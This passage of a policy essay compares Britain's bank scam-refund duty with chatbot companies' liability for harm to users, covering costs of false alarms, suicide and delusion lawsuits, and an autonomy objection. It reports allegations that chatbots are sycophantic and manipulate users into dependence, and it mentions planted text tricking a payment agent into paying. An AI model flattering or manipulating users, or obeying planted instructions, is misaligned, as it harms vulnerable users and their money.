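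Nobody knows how many legitimate payments banks delayed, because the banks gave Frontier no comparable figures on holds or false positives. The evaluation therefore estimates the savings from catching more fraud but not the cost of mistaken interruptions.

### The costs and benefits

Under the duty, banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%, but total refunds stayed about the same because there was less fraud. The regulator says firms now refund 97% of claims within the duty's scope. Their annual spending on prevention, claims and compliance rose by an estimated £44–56 million.

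The table starts from Frontier's estimates. The last two rows add the regulator's forecast, made before the duty began, of what delays and extra checks would cost consumers.

| Change | Value per year | Running net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Less fraud, from scams reported within six months | +£73m | £73m |
| Banks' extra spending | −£44m to −£56m | £17m to £29m |
| Same percentage fall in scams reported later | +£18m | £35m to £47m |
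| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the duty caused all of it | −£39m | −£4m to £8m |
| Delays and extra checks for consumers | −£6m to −£25m | −£29m to £2m |

Frontier still expects the overall benefit to be positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the duty. Its calculations also leave out victims' distress. Even in the worst case, the policy would prevent about 31,300 scams a year, so it would cover its costs if preventing each scam were worth about £930 beyond the money saved. That figure seems modest, given that 85% of victims in a survey by the regulator reported long-term effects.

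### Careless customers and online platforms

The regulator has found no evidence of reckless behaviour by customers, which some people feared guaranteed refunds would encourage. Banks have rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer was not cautious enough, and 0.5% because the claim was false.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. Banks told Frontier that the caution rule is hard to use, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that customers are careful. A few banks also suspect more false claims than they can prove. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it could not have made most people less careful. Its effect on caution can't be fairly tested until the refund is widely known.

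UK Finance argues that only banks refund victims and that this is not stopping fraud, because most scams begin online or by phone. The claim that refunds are not stopping fraud is too strong, given the fall that Frontier measured, though criminals do seem to be adapting. Consumers' losses on scam payments abroad, which the refund duty doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

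The banks have a better case for sharing the cost with online platforms, where about 69% of cases and 30% of losses start. FF News reports that the Payments Association, another trade body, wants platforms to share liability and verify advertisers' identities. The association had earlier asked the government to consider a "Tech Levy" on the principle that the polluter pays, FF News also reported.

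The refund duty offers some support for this. Receiving banks had paid almost nothing before, and some of the largest falls in fraud were at these banks once they had to pay half of each refund. A social network that paid part of each loss would have a similar reason to remove fake adverts. Dividing the bill would be harder, because a victim may see an advert on one platform, move to a messaging app and end up on the phone.

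### What an AI company gains and loses

No comparable rule makes a chatbot company pay a set share of the harm, so it pays only if someone sues and wins or settles. Most people who suffer ordinary harm from a chatbot never sue, so the company's share of that harm, s, is close to zero. The company bears more of the cost of a mistaken interruption, because an irritated user can cancel or switch to a competitor. It therefore has an incentive to interrupt too little.

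OpenAI may also gain from longer use. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. They say it manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent, and they cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it does not judge ChatGPT's success by how much time people spend using it.

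The business incentives are mixed. A subscriber who pays a flat fee and talks for 14 hours a day, as Allan Brooks did, costs far more to serve than one who asks one question a day, but may be less likely to cancel. Advertising rewards longer sessions more directly, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026.

A company that charges for an agent by usage earns nothing while the agent waits for approval. But an agent's mistakes often cause losses that can be measured in money, so a law could divide those losses between firms, as British law does for payment fraud. It is unclear whether the British law already applies when a criminal plants text that tricks a consumer's agent into paying, because the law covers consumers who were themselves deceived.

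### The lawsuits over suicides and delusions

An early test was the lawsuit Megan Garcia filed in Florida against Character.AI after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The company argued that its chatbot was a service producing speech protected by the First Amendment. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

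Most of the suits against OpenAI are in San Francisco. The court there coordinated 12 of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a suit by Brooks. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have reached a verdict.

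These suits mostly allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the families would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI replies that strict liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the outcome is uncertain because courts have usually treated software as a service.

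Some of the claims are about a missed interruption. The father of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son began expressing suicidal thoughts. Ending the chat might have left the boy more alone, so a court that faulted OpenAI for keeping the chat open could push companies towards a worse design. A ruling that faulted OpenAI for failing to bring in a person would be more useful.

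OpenAI is making a related argument in Florida, where a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that defence, companies may have a reason not to monitor conversations closely, because a classifier's flag is evidence that the company knew. But companies may report far too many people if courts impose a broad duty to warn.

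The attorneys general rely mainly on another claim, that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. Florida made similar claims in June, so nine state courts will consider them in parallel and may disagree.

### Duties in statute

In addition to reminders, California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. California also requires operators to publish the procedure and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made. Only California's law lets injured people sue. Neither law requires the procedure to cover delusions, and it is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion.

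Under these laws, a chatbot company can meet its duty to have a procedure by showing a helpline number, whether or not that helps anyone. Britain's refund duty gives banks a reason to keep improving their procedures, because even a bank with excellent ones must pay when a fraud gets through. But a refund duty requires a measurable loss, and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on a suicidal crisis or a delusion.

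### The autonomy objection

Suppose that a company did bear every cost in the right proportion. Some people would still object to the interruption itself.

A widow might want to send £20,000 to a man she met online, even though she knows he may be lying, because she would rather take that risk than spend another year alone. It is her money, and no bank knows how much the hope of companionship matters to her. Similarly, an adult may believe that a home-made theory overturns physics, or that God speaks through an AI. Most odd beliefs do little harm, and a few turn out to be true. A company that interrupts conversations about them has to decide which beliefs are unhealthy. Its mistakes will mostly affect religious and eccentric people, who never chose the company to judge their beliefs.

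Monitoring has a downside even when no interruption follows. People use private conversations to try out views they don't yet hold, and they may write less freely if they know a program scores every message.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users brought a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled people about privacy because outside companies' staff review millions of chats without consent. OpenAI also faces claims that it ignored danger in some conversations.

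### Brief interruptions and false alarms

John Stuart Mill, who defended this kind of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), also suggested the best reply. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the passer-by should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

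An interruption follows that rule fairly closely if it is short, includes a reason and lets the person object. It prompts them to reconsider in a calmer state but leaves the decision with them. They may resent it at first and be glad of it later. One firm told Frontier Economics that some customers complained about the extra checks but then accepted that the bank was acting in their interests.

This reply does not work for people who never change their minds. The woman in Singapore still believed in the fake Elon Musk months after the police restricted her accounts, so her later judgement can't justify the restrictions. The police have to justify them by pointing to her illness or the harm to her family.

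False alarms are a more common problem. The earlier example produced 18 false alarms for every real case of psychosis or mania. If the interruption is a ten-second notice, those 18 people lose three minutes in total, and most would probably accept that in return for the same protection. If it is a day-long lockout, they lose 18 days in total. If a stranger reads each flagged conversation, 18 people lose their privacy for every person in trouble.

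False alarms also add up over time. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users each week would flag 41% of them at least once a year if its errors were independent. In practice, errors cluster on the same users, so a novelist or a devout believer could see the notice every week. Mill's argument therefore supports showing a short notice on weak evidence, but further checks are needed before locking a user out or having a person read the conversation.

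A better detector would answer only part of the objection, because even a perfect one has to scan every conversation to find the few that matter. Companies can reduce the loss of privacy by deleting scores that lead to no action, and by telling users before a person reads a chat unless someone is in immediate danger.

The objection is weaker in one respect against a chatbot company than against a bank. A bank intervenes in a customer's dealings with someone else, but a chatbot company's own product produces half the conversation. Nobody has a right to keep hearing a false claim from a company's product. The company can correct or withhold the chatbot's replies without overriding the user, who can still believe the theory and look for support elsewhere.

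The right to object can also lead to missed cases. Brooks would probably have dismissed an early notice, and a company that pays only for missed cases will not want to let him. For such a company, t is close to zero, so the cheapest policy is to interrupt almost everyone. Lawmakers who make companies liable for missed cases should therefore make them pay for mistaken interruptions as well. British banks already have to cover the interest and charges that result from delaying a payment, and an AI company could owe something similar to a customer whose account it wrongly locks.
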